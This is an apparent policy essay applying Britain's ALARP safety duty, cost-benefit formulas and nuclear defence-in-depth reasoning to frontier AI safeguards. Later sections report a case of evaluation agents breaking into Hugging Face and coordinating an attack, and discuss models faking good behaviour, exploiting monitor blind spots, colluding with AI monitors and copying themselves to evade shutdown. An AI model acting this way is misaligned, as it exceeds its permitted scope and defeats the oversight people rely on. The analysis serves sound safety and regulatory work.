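Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires them to protect other people from the risks of their work, with the same qualification. ALARP is the regulators' shorthand for this duty, which applies to every employer in Great Britain, as ONR notes in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

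That wording does not exempt software companies. A company can breach section 3 before anyone is hurt, because the Court of Appeal held in a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum that "risk" in the section means the possibility of danger. It is much less clear whether a court would apply the section to a crime that a stranger committed with a model's help. HSE expects duty-holders to consider reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which includes some misuse of a powerful model. But HSE counts only risks that duty-holders can control, or whose consequences they can limit, through the way they run their business. A developer would probably argue that it does not control what criminals do. However, a developer that hosts a model can control who uses it and what it will answer.

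The European Commission thought the British duty was too lenient. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and let member states excuse them only in narrow circumstances, such as unforeseeable events beyond their control. The Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave British employers a further excuse, based on cost. In 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case (C-127/05) because the Commission had not shown that the British clause breached the directive. Britain could therefore keep its wording, but the court did not endorse gross disproportion as the right test. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design out risks as far as "technically feasible", which on its face is closer to what Asquith called "physically possible".

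The domestic authority for the gross disproportion test is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety professionals' magazine SHP, objects that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act. HSE says that the courts have given little guidance on what the duty means. A legislature that wanted the test for AI would be wise to write it into the statute instead of relying on the judge's remarks in *Edwards*.

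### Good practice comes first

Inspectors make most ALARP decisions without calculation, by comparing the company's precautions with *relevant good practice*. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (HSE, 2003) defines this as the standards of risk control that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. These standards may come from official codes, HSE guidance, standards bodies or trade associations. They can also be unwritten, if an industry has a well-defined and established way of doing something. Approved Codes of Practice have a special status. If a company did not follow one, a court will find it at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

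Following good practice saves a company work because whoever established it has already considered the risks, the costs and what is technically possible. HSE treats good practice as a minimum. A company may use a different method if it can show that the method is at least as safe, but it can't use a cost-benefit analysis to argue for less protection.

In good practice, HSE also favours eliminating a hazard or controlling it at source with engineering over procedures and protective equipment, which depend on people doing the right thing every time. In AI, terms of service that forbid weapons research are a procedural control. Keeping the most dangerous technical details out of the training data is closer to control at source, if it works.

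Good practice may not be enough where an accident could harm many people, or where a technology is too new for good practice to have developed. HSE then expects the company to follow whatever good practice applies, look for further measures to reduce the risk, and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. In its withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites, HSE put this as two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

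The operator answers the first question with a list of measures, before anyone has estimated a probability. This would suit AI developers, who can list safeguards far more easily than they can say how likely a disaster is. The list might include a longer period of testing, identity checks for users of advanced biology features, tighter security for the model's weights, and a slower release. The developer would then have to justify each omission. If several options pass the test, HSE requires the option or combination that leaves the lowest risk. It does not accept a much lower cost as a reason to choose a less protective option.

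When the possible consequences are severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of major hazard sites, went further and called for operators to implement any measure that looked reasonable at first sight if the uncertainty was large or the worst case could kill many people. A developer under that rule couldn't refuse an obviously sensible safeguard on the grounds that nobody had proved the danger.

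### What counts as a cost

For measures that are neither obviously worthwhile nor obviously excessive, the company may need to express both the risk reduction and the sacrifice in money. The sacrifice includes the cost of installation, operation, training and maintenance, along with any continuing loss of output. A machine guard that slows production causes such a loss, and so does a filter that makes a chatbot slower or causes it to refuse harmless requests. The company must subtract any savings from the measure, and it can't inflate the total by pricing a more expensive version than it needs.

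HSE ignores the duty-holder's size and finances, and the viability of the particular project, when judging what is reasonably practicable, because it wants a level playing field. A start-up could not claim that it was too poor for a safeguard that was reasonably practicable for a large laboratory, and the large laboratory would not have to spend more merely because it was rich.

How to count delay would probably cause more arguments. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows a company to count production lost while it installs a safety measure as a cost. If the production is only postponed, as when oil stays in the field for later, the company can count little more than interest and some operating costs. Postponing an AI release is partly a real loss, because a newer model may make the postponed one obsolete within months.

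HSE also excludes costs that fall on other people. A developer could count its own lost sales from a delay, but not the loss to patients who would have benefited from a medical discovery made with the model. That seems a serious omission for a technology with large public benefits, but it stops a company from defending a cheap safeguard by citing benefits that nobody can check.

A safeguard can also move a risk instead of removing it. HSE gives the example of a fan that clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them at the neighbours. The company must subtract the harm to the neighbours from the benefit to the workers. AI developers might similarly argue that suspicious customers they refuse could turn to a rival's less guarded model. But under the withdrawn note on major hazards, transferred risk counted only to the extent that the duty-holder controlled it. On that reading, a developer could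 not treat its own safeguard as less valuable because a rival's were lax.

### The formula

The main benefit is the number of deaths that the measure should prevent, multiplied by the *value of preventing a fatality* (VPF). The VPF is the total that people would pay for small reductions in their own risk that together prevent one expected death, not the price of a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the VPF is 100,000 × £20, or £2 million.

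HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in R2P2 in 2001, £1,336,800 in 2003 and about £1.65 million in 2008. It doubled the 2003 figure for deaths from cancer. The Department for Transport's figure for road deaths, one of the sources for HSE's, had reached about £2 million by the early 2020s. The value rises with prices and incomes, so users have to keep revising it, as UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, did in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (January 2026).

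The company must adopt a measure unless:

cost > disproportion factor × VPF × expected deaths averted

The number of deaths a safety measure is expected to avert is the reduction in the yearly chance of the accident, times the number of people the accident would kill, times the number of years the measure lasts. A full analysis also counts the injuries, illness and emergency costs, such as evacuation, that the measure would avoid.

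The *disproportion factor* expresses Asquith's weighting in favour of safety as a number. HSE has no formula for it and wants companies to argue for a value case by case, but it reports some rules of thumb, including those it gave to the Sizewell B inquiry.

| Source | Situation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's submission to the Sizewell B inquiry | Risks to workers | Up to 3 |
| The same | Low risks to the public | 2 |
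| The same | High risks to the public | 10 |
| HSE's withdrawn note on major hazards | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| The same | At the limit of tolerability | At least 10 |
| HSE's checklist | Explosion with 20 deaths | More than 10 "unlikely" |

In practice 10 seems to be the maximum factor, although the note on major hazards called it a minimum at the limit of tolerability. With a VPF of £2 million, a factor of 10 requires a company to spend up to £20 million to prevent one expected death. A developer that would lose £100 million by delaying a model for a month of extra safety work would have to accept the delay if the work prevented five or more expected deaths.

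Two HSE examples show why the probability matters so much. HSE's introductory guide calls spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people "obviously proportionate". With a VPF of £2 million and a factor of 10, that is true only if the measure reduces the chance of the explosion over the measure's lifetime by at least 1 in 3,000. HSE's checklist considers a plant with a 25-year life and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Using 2003 values, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating that risk at £9,283, so with a factor of 10 the most it could require the operator to spend is about £93,000.

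### A chemical plant and an AI safeguard

Suppose a measure at a chemical plant cuts the yearly chance of an accident with 20 deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and lasts 25 years. The yearly chance falls by 0.00009, which averts 0.045 expected deaths over the 25 years. At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £90,000, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the company must spend up to about £900,000 on the measure.

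That figure leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that come later. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5% a year for costs, but an effective 1.5% for safety benefits, because it assumes that people value safety more as they grow richer. At 1.5%, the plant's justified spending falls to about £750,000 if the company pays for everything at the start. Discounting makes little difference for an AI safeguard that will be out of date in a year or two.

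Suppose an AI system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody will misuse it to kill 1,000 people, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard averts half an expected death a year, a benefit worth £1 million. With a factor of 10, the formula justifies spending up to £10 million a year.

But under the British societal line, an accident with 1,000 or more deaths may happen no more than once in 100,000 years, so this risk is 100 times too high before the safeguard and 50 times too high after it. HSE does not allow cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. If a regulator applied the societal line to AI, the developer would have to find much stronger safeguards or withdraw the system, even if the next safeguard cost far more than £10 million.

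The individual limit gives the opposite result. If the victims could be anyone in the United Kingdom, each of its nearly 70 million people faces a risk of about 1 in 70 million a year, which is far inside the broadly acceptable region. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would probably ask for nothing beyond good practice. Under the withdrawn note, inspectors were to consider individual and societal risk separately and require a measure if either risk made it reasonably practicable.

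If the developer does reduce the chance to the societal limit of 1 in 100,000, another safeguard that halved it would justify spending only £100,000 a year, perhaps less than one engineer's salary. The sum is small because the formula uses expected deaths, and a very unlikely disaster adds few of them even if it would kill 1,000 people. HSE believes the judgement on gross disproportion should also reflect society's greater aversion to large accidents, but the factor of 10 already includes about as much extra weight as its guidance normally allows. The limit and good practice may therefore require much more of a developer than the formula does for rare disasters. The result is different for extinction because the number of deaths is so large.

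These results depend on the assumed probabilities. HSE warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and the note on major hazards put the uncertainty in accident frequencies at a factor of ten or more. To reject a measure, a company therefore has to show that its cost would still be grossly disproportionate under less favourable assumptions. If the AI safeguard cost £25 million a year, it would exceed the £10 million threshold by a factor of 2.5. HSE would not find that a compelling reason to reject the safeguard if the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the developer could confidently reject only a safeguard that cost more than £100 million.

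### Good practice among AI developers

Because the formula is so sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well, an ALARP duty for AI would rely heavily on good practice. Good practice is an awkward standard here, because methods change within months and AI companies largely set the norm for one another.

HSE warns inspectors that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice or reduce risks far enough. If every AI developer released models after two weeks of safety testing, that would not be evidence that two weeks was all that was reasonably practicable, since developers are under commercial pressure. HSE also says that the best company's practice does not automatically set the standard. A few firms may adopt stricter controls for their reputation or because of an agreement with staff, and inspectors should not enforce those controls on other firms until HSE has evaluated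 them.

Somebody outside the AI companies has to decide what counts as good practice. Otherwise, a developer could cite its rivals' weak safeguards as the norm, and they could cite its weak safeguards in return. HSE establishes good practice in discussion with employers, trade unions, professional bodies, other government departments and suppliers. No British regulator yet has the job of doing this for frontier AI.

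HSE also lets a company relax a voluntary standard that exceeds good practice, provided it still meets a standard that HSE accepts as ALARP. An AI developer that wanted to drop an expensive safeguard because its competitors didn't use it would have no recognised standard to point to. It would have to show from first principles that the cost of keeping the safeguard was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Lost customers might count towards that cost, but competitors' lack of the safeguard would not prove that the cost was disproportionate.

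The speed of change is harder to deal with. HSE accepts that good practice changes as technology improves, costs fall and knowledge of the hazard grows, and it expects duty-holders to keep up. A new standard in the chemical industry may last for years, but a recommended AI safeguard may become nearly useless overnight if somebody publishes a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that defeats a model's training to refuse. A code that named particular techniques would go out of date quickly, and companies could comply with it fully while their protection declined.

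A regulator could instead define good practice by results. It might require a safeguard to withstand a set number of hours of attack by independent experts, with a fresh test whenever someone finds a new method of attack. Developers could then change techniques without waiting for permission. For practices that change more slowly, such as controlling staff access or reporting incidents, they could borrow from other dangerous industries. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government makes nuclear duty-holders responsible for identifying good practice, including from other high-hazard sectors.

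HSE asks less of old plants than of new ones, partly because retrofitting them can be expensive or dangerous. This allowance should usually be small for old AI models that run on the developer's own computers. A filter outside the model can often protect an older version as well as the latest one. If the old model can't be made reasonably safe, the developer can move its customers to a newer one much more easily than an operator can replace a refinery.

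### Is the duty too vague?

The best-known complaint about ALARP is that the meaning of "reasonably" is unclear. Many people told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the British government set up to review nuclear regulation, that uncertainty over "reasonably practicable" made companies and regulators cautious and unwilling to challenge each other. They said this caused delays and raised costs. The UK government's guidance for the nuclear industry, *Ways of working*, acknowledges that operators can find it hard to show they have met the duty.

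The same complaint has nearly ended a similar rule in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. In July 2026 it proposed to drop the term. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour where drivers must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He asked whether that meant 50, 45 or 25. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that without the rule companies would lose an incentive to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public.

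Nieh's comparison is good, but it doesn't quite prove his point. Drivers in Britain must obey a speed limit and also drive with due care, which may mean going well below the limit in fog. They manage without a table of speeds for every kind of weather. The British duty is also more specific than "go slower", because it concerns whether a company should adopt a particular measure at a particular cost. Where good practice exists, the company can look up the answer.

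The NRC does not plan to rely on fixed limits alone either. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency considered a pure "go/no-go" system but rejected it in favour of a "graded approach to dose management", which would keep some judgement below the limit under a different name.

The British government has chosen to clarify the duty instead. It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers, and in March 2026 it promised a consultation by the summer and final changes by the end of the year. A definition would help AI developers too, if it fixed the VPF, a range of factors and a way to handle uncertainty. But the biggest source of vagueness in their case, the probability of harm, would remain. Two developers could use the same formula with risk estimates that differ a hundredfold and reach opposite conclusions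 about the same safeguard, so it matters who has to prove the case and to whom.

### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

The government also believes that the nuclear industry has applied ALARP too strictly. Its main example is ONR's target for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site, which is 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year, compared with the 2.6 mSv that the average person in Britain receives from all sources. It says the target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit. In a separate policy paper, the government says decision-makers should treat time as a risk in its own right and, where further safety measures would bring only marginal benefit, record that judgement and move on.

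HSE's guidance partly supports the critics. It lists as fallacies the ideas that ALARP means continually raising standards or insisting on every possible control. The arithmetic supports this. On the usual assumption that a sievert of radiation carries about a 5% chance of fatal cancer, a dose of 0.02 mSv carries a chance of 1 in a million. Removing that dose is worth £2 a year per person at a VPF of £2 million, or £4 if the value is doubled for cancer. Even a factor of 10 would justify spending only £40 a year for each person exposed. An upgrade that costs millions and protects a few hundred people therefore fails the test by a wide margin.

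The excess therefore seems to come from how people apply the duty. This is roughly the government's view too, since it is not revising the tolerability framework. But a duty that careful organisations regularly misapply has a practical fault, even if its logic is sound. An operator that needs a regulator's approval may well find it quicker to install one more device than to spend a year arguing that the device is unnecessary.

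The test is also deliberately biased towards spending on safety. At a factor of 10, a company could have to spend £20 million to avert one death when the same money, spent on ordinary road safety, might avert ten. HSE defends the bias as a way to make up for imprecise estimates, whose errors lead to more deaths as the risk rises. For AI the bias may be too small. If an estimate of the risk could be a hundred times too low, a factor of 10 does not cover the error, and a company could satisfy an ALARP calculation while spending far too little.

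### Innovation

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that the use of relevant good practice had become "far too prescriptive" and that its rigid application stifled innovation. Regulators and companies often treated it as mandatory, so each improvement became the minimum for the next project. A new design then has to match every precaution in the old one, even precautions against dangers the new design doesn't have.

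ONR has responded with a policy on how its inspectors should use good practice. According to Wangmo, the policy emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and that inspectors can draw on many sources, including industry and international practice. HSE argues more broadly that a duty to reach a goal leaves companies free to choose the means, which a detailed rulebook would not. But an unfamiliar method must be at least as effective as the familiar one, and developers have little history from which to show this for new AI safeguards. A developer could run a new safeguard alongside the old one until it had enough evidence, though it would have to pay for both.

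The government wants to go further and let ONR take climate, economic growth and national security into account. AI companies could ask for the same treatment, and they would claim enormous benefits. Counting the loss of those benefits as a cost in an ALARP calculation would be risky. If a developer could count a £10 billion loss to the economy for each month's delay, it could reject almost any safeguard that took time, including one expected to prevent hundreds of deaths. Wider benefits are a better reason for allowing an activity than for omitting a precaution.

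ALARP may leave AI developers too free to innovate. HSE says that it cannot reject a design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" would be impossible without it, and can only ask how to reduce its risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. But a frontier developer could describe its purpose as building the most capable model possible. If a regulator accepted that description, the duty could require better safeguards for the model but not a less capable model. Only an upper limit on risk could then prevent the model's release.

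## When many partial safeguards are enough

Whether a developer can meet an upper limit on risk depends on how well its safeguards work together. No known method of making AI safe is reliable enough on its own, so many researchers hope to combine several imperfect ones: training, testing, monitoring, limits on access, and plans for responding to incidents. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast it with the older hope of finding a single dependable solution. They note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind relies on it in its plans against misuse.

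Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten can be much safer than a single technique that fails one time in 100. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, the chance of failure is 1 in 10, which is worse than the single technique. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that people recommend layers of protection for AI without working out how much protection each layer adds. Under ALARP, a developer would need to know this for every safeguard it considered adding.

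### Barriers in a nuclear power station

HSE's nuclear document gives a simplified example. The main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, and the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance that the pumps fail and the reactor keeps running is therefore 1 in 10 million a year. HSE considered this remote enough to need no further precautions, unless a single event could affect both systems.

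Even after shutdown, the reactor needs water to remove the remaining heat. If one emergency water system is not reliable enough, the inspector is likely to insist on a second, which is called *redundancy*. But if both systems run on the same electricity supply, one power failure stops both. The inspector may then want one system to run on electricity and the other on steam, which is called *diversity*.

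A power failure that stops both systems is a *common-cause failure*. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) lists four ways safety systems can depend on each other. The systems may share a service such as electricity, stand in the same place, work on the same principle, or suffer from the same human mistake. Operators can put fire walls between diesel generators, use separate maintenance teams, and avoid buying parts for two supposedly different systems from the same subcontractor. These precautions do not prevent every common-cause failure. ONR cites the 2011 accident at Fukushima, where a single event disrupted all the safety systems regardless of their diversity or separation.

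For this reason, ONR limits the reliability that an operator can claim for any one system, however many backup parts it contains. The limit is usually between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100,000. In 1992 HSE would accept no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety software, and it insisted that new plants back up a computer-based shutdown system with a simpler, hardwired one. HSE thought that building software in deliberately different ways brought useful but not dramatic benefits.

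Nuclear regulators also want barriers at five successive stages of an accident, as independent of one another as possible. ONR keeps the five stages in its 2026 draft principles. AI has no official equivalent, but its safeguards fit these stages roughly as follows.

| Level | Aim at a nuclear plant | Possible AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults by design | Remove dangerous material from the training data; train the model to refuse |
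| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Monitor how customers use the model |
| 3 | Stop a fault from becoming an accident | Block dangerous output; suspend the account |
| 4 | Control a severe accident | Shut the model down |
| 5 | Limit the harm outside the plant | Warn victims; repair vulnerable software; treat the sick |

Testing is missing from the table because it doesn't stop an accident by itself. It helps the developer find weak barriers and estimate how often they fail.

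### Mistakes that defeat several barriers

People can also be a common cause of failure in several safeguards. HSE reasoned that an operator's mistake may have little effect on the total risk if it can disable only one protection system, because several systems must normally fail before the reactor is in serious danger. HSE worried more about mistakes that affect several systems. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the signals and deliberately suspended the emergency core cooling. At Chernobyl, staff removed one safety device after another to run an experiment. People who do such things often mean well but have misunderstood the state of the plant.

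According to HSE, analysts can account for human error in a risk estimate by using past incidents to judge how far the safety systems fall short of full independence, and by estimating the error directly. They have good data on slips and lapses, but serious misunderstandings are too rare to give a reliable rate for a particular design. Analysts can still judge which of two plants has better defences, such as clear alarms, a varied supervisory staff and built-in delays. HSE also argued that errors with few data must be very rare, which limits how much they can add to the risk. It concluded that a well-designed system could keep human and other hard-to-quantify factors from raising the probability of a large release as much as tenfold.

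Scarce failure data is a sign of safety only after long experience. Nuclear power stations had run for decades when HSE made this argument, whereas a new AI model may have few recorded failures because it is new. At an AI company, one mistake can also weaken several safeguards at once. A manager who is late with a release could shorten the tests, relax the output filter and move the staff who read the monitoring alerts to other work.

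### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a dangerous request must get past five barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the request gets past all five once in 100,000 attempts.

Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with a *beta factor* (β), the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If q is the chance that one barrier fails and n is the number of barriers, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

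βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The first term covers a shared cause that defeats every barrier together, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.005, or 1 in 200, however many barriers there are.

| Barriers of the same kind | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 71 |
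| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 171 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 197 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 |

A sixth barrier of the same kind lowers the risk by about 0.14%. A sixth barrier that also fails one time in ten, but does not share the common cause, lowers it by 90%, to about 1 in 2,000, and so prevents more than 600 times as many failures.

The formula is crude. IGEM, the professional body for gas engineers, says in its guidance that the basic beta model applies to simple systems in which either of two components is enough. With five barriers, some shared causes might defeat two or three and leave the rest intact, so the true failure rate may be lower than 1 in 200. The result also depends heavily on β. If β is 1%, all five barriers fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, and if it is 20%, about once in 50. Adding more barriers of the same kind would hardly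 change either figure.

### When to stop adding safeguards

Under ALARP, the developer stops adding safeguards when the cost of every remaining option is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. To find that point, it estimates the residual risk with its present safeguards, lists possible additions, and works out how much each would reduce that risk. It adopts an addition whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, then estimates the risk again, because each new safeguard changes how much the next one would reduce it.

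Suppose somebody makes a serious attempt about once in 100 years to use a model for an attack that would kill 1,000 people. The same five barriers stand in the way. The last column below uses the earlier figure of £20 million per expected death averted.

| Assumption about the barriers | Yearly chance of the attack with five barriers | Most the developer must pay each year for a sixth |
|---|---|---|
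| All independent | 1 in 10 million | £1,800 |
| 5% shared cause, sixth of the same kind | 1 in 20,000 | £1,400 |
| 5% shared cause, sixth of a different kind | 1 in 20,000 | £900,000 |

A developer that assumed independence would stop at five barriers. The British societal line for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the developer would estimate its risk at a hundredth of that, at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. With a 5% shared cause, the true risk is five times the line. In that case the £900,000 does not cap what the developer must spend, because it must get below the line or withdraw the model. A sufficiently different sixth barrier would bring the risk down to about 1 in 200,000 a year, just inside the tolerable region. A seventh barrier, equally reliable and different again, would justify spending up to £90,000 a year. If every remaining option cost far more than that,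 the developer could stop adding barriers.

The developer should also compare whole combinations of safeguards. Two safeguards that do much the same job can each look unnecessary while the other is in place, so reviewing them separately could lead the developer to remove both.

Extra barriers can also do harm. ONR gives the example of pressure-relief valves, where adding valves makes it less likely that all of them stick shut but more likely that one opens when it shouldn't. An AI filter that blocks a doctor's harmless question makes a similar error. The developer has to measure the lost usefulness with all the filters running, because together they may block far more harmless requests than any one of them would alone.

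### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Dung and Mai checked seven ways of training or designing safe AI against seven conditions that might defeat them, including a sudden jump in capability, a model that learns early to fake good behaviour, and collusion between AI systems. The three cheapest methods share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on an AI system's ratings, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three fit into the standard way of building today's models and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

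Other methods had different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It may miss early deception, but unlike debate, it does not need a human judge who can follow a superhuman argument. Dung and Mai think the two methods would cover nearly all the conditions on their list if developers could make them work together. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations, a problem that affected six of the seven methods.

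Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It gives no probabilities, and some entries in their table are doubtful. For example, they list one method as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and government controls. Those might fail for quite different reasons, so the results apply more to combining training methods than to defence in depth as a whole.

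Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around each of two small open models and attacked them with automated methods. They predicted the combined failure rate from tests of single safeguards, and the prediction was too low in every comparison precise enough to be conclusive. Together, the safeguards also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. The best safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack, which used a thirtieth of the search effort, got past it 19% of the time.

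They could not show that any pair of safeguards failed together because of a shared mechanism. Some harmful requests get past a model more easily than others, and this alone makes safeguards fail on the same requests. For an ALARP estimate, the joint failure rate matters more than its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If certain requests are hard for every filter to catch, adding another filter may not help much. The models dated from 2023 and were far weaker than today's frontier models, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact percentages.

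Many developers also want AI systems to check one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a basic architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Buying the monitor from another company may help less than it appears to, because models from different vendors give the same wrong answer in most of the cases where both are wrong, according to the survey of earlier work in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026).

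Long before language models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of their experiment with AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 different models, write 48 versions of the original program in three programming languages. They found substantial common-mode failure, with mistakes shared across versions despite the different models and languages.

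Copies of a single model have even more in common. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If each agent had an independent 1 in 100 chance of joining, we would expect about 12 to join. These agents shared both their training and a channel of communication. About 500 did not join, so such agents don't all behave identically, but a safety argument could not have counted them as 1,200 independent checks on one another.

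### Will partial failures give warning?

Optimists can accept much of this evidence, because correlation reduces the value of a safeguard without necessarily removing it. For two safeguards with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the chance that both fail on the same request as:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each fail one time in ten and the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time. That is much worse than the 1% expected if the failures were independent, but the second safeguard still stops nearly half of what the first misses. Several such safeguards could reduce the risk a good deal, particularly if some of them, such as security guards or checks on orders of dangerous materials, have nothing to do with the model.

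The other part of the optimistic case is that safeguards probably won't all fail without warning. HSE observed that the events leading up to a reactor accident usually develop slowly, though the last stage may be sudden. At Chernobyl these events took many hours. Modern reactors need no human action for the first half hour after shutdown, so operators have time to think and get advice. AI developers could similarly learn from small failures of weaker models before they build stronger ones. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026).

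If the five barriers fail independently, there are 45 near misses, in which four barriers fail and one holds, for every attempt that gets past all five. A developer that recorded how every barrier performed would probably have warning before a disaster. With a 5% shared cause, about 14 attempts get past all five barriers for each near miss, so disaster is more likely and the developer loses most of the warning.

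Pessimists expect shared causes of failure to dominate once models are capable enough. A model trying to avoid its developer's control might search for gaps in its safeguards, which a reactor does not do. It could behave well in training and tests, recognise the monitor's blind spots, and wait. A monitor built from a similar model might miss the same signs or even collude with it. All five safeguards would appear to work until the model defeated them.

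Greater capability could be a common cause of failure even without deception. Suppose a new model is better at finding ways around safeguards, so that each barrier fails one time in two instead of one in ten. Five otherwise independent barriers would then all fail once in 32 attempts instead of once in 100,000. The stack would be about 3,000 times more likely to fail even though no barrier had changed, and test results from the previous model would not reveal this.

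The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. It was a warning that led OpenAI to act. But OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only a week after it ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A week might be soon enough to repair a company's computers, but too late to contain a contagious virus. The nuclear regulator ONR recognises this difference in its draft principles, which expect operators to show that they have practically eliminated any radioactive release too early for emergency measures to work. This means the release must be physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

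The optimistic case therefore seems stronger for human misuse of current models, where attempts are frequent and investigators can study the many that fail. It is weaker for a model that can recognise its safeguards and hide its intentions, because a clean record might mean that the safeguards work or that the model has learned to pass the tests.

A regulator could make a developer's case less dependent on this dispute. It could require test attacks on the complete set of safeguards, repeated for each more capable model. It could also limit the reliability that a developer may claim for any group of safeguards that rely on similar AI. For the most serious harms, it could require at least one barrier that works even if the model is deceptive and every AI monitor fails. HSE noted that a reactor's protection systems are normally simpler than the system they protect, because they only have to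 stop a process, not control it. A switch that physically disconnects a model's computers is simple for the same reason, but it only works if somebody uses it before the model has copied itself elsewhere.

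## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough

The AI probabilities in the worked examples so far are invented. A regulator would need real estimates, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system exceeds it. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem. The accidents they most wanted to prevent had hardly ever happened, so they could not estimate the risk by counting them.

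### How engineers estimate the risk from a reactor

The designers of the first nuclear power stations could not calculate how likely a plant was to fail. According to HSE, they made every part extremely robust and added layers of protection wherever they thought a failure was possible. Over the next few decades, engineers developed *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), which British nuclear regulators call probabilistic safety analysis. It breaks an unprecedented disaster down into smaller failures that people have seen many times.

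The analyst first lists the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. An *event tree* then shows what could happen after each one. The reactor may or may not shut down, the emergency cooling may or may not start, and each possibility adds a branch. The probability of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. HSE's example of the failed feedwater pumps, which multiplied 1 in 100 by 1 in 100,000, is a single branch.

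A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply they share fails. If each pump independently fails once in 100 demands, both fail once in 10,000. If the power supply fails once in 1,000 demands, the cooling fails about once in 900. An engineer can also see from the tree that the power supply is the part to improve, since better pumps would hardly help.

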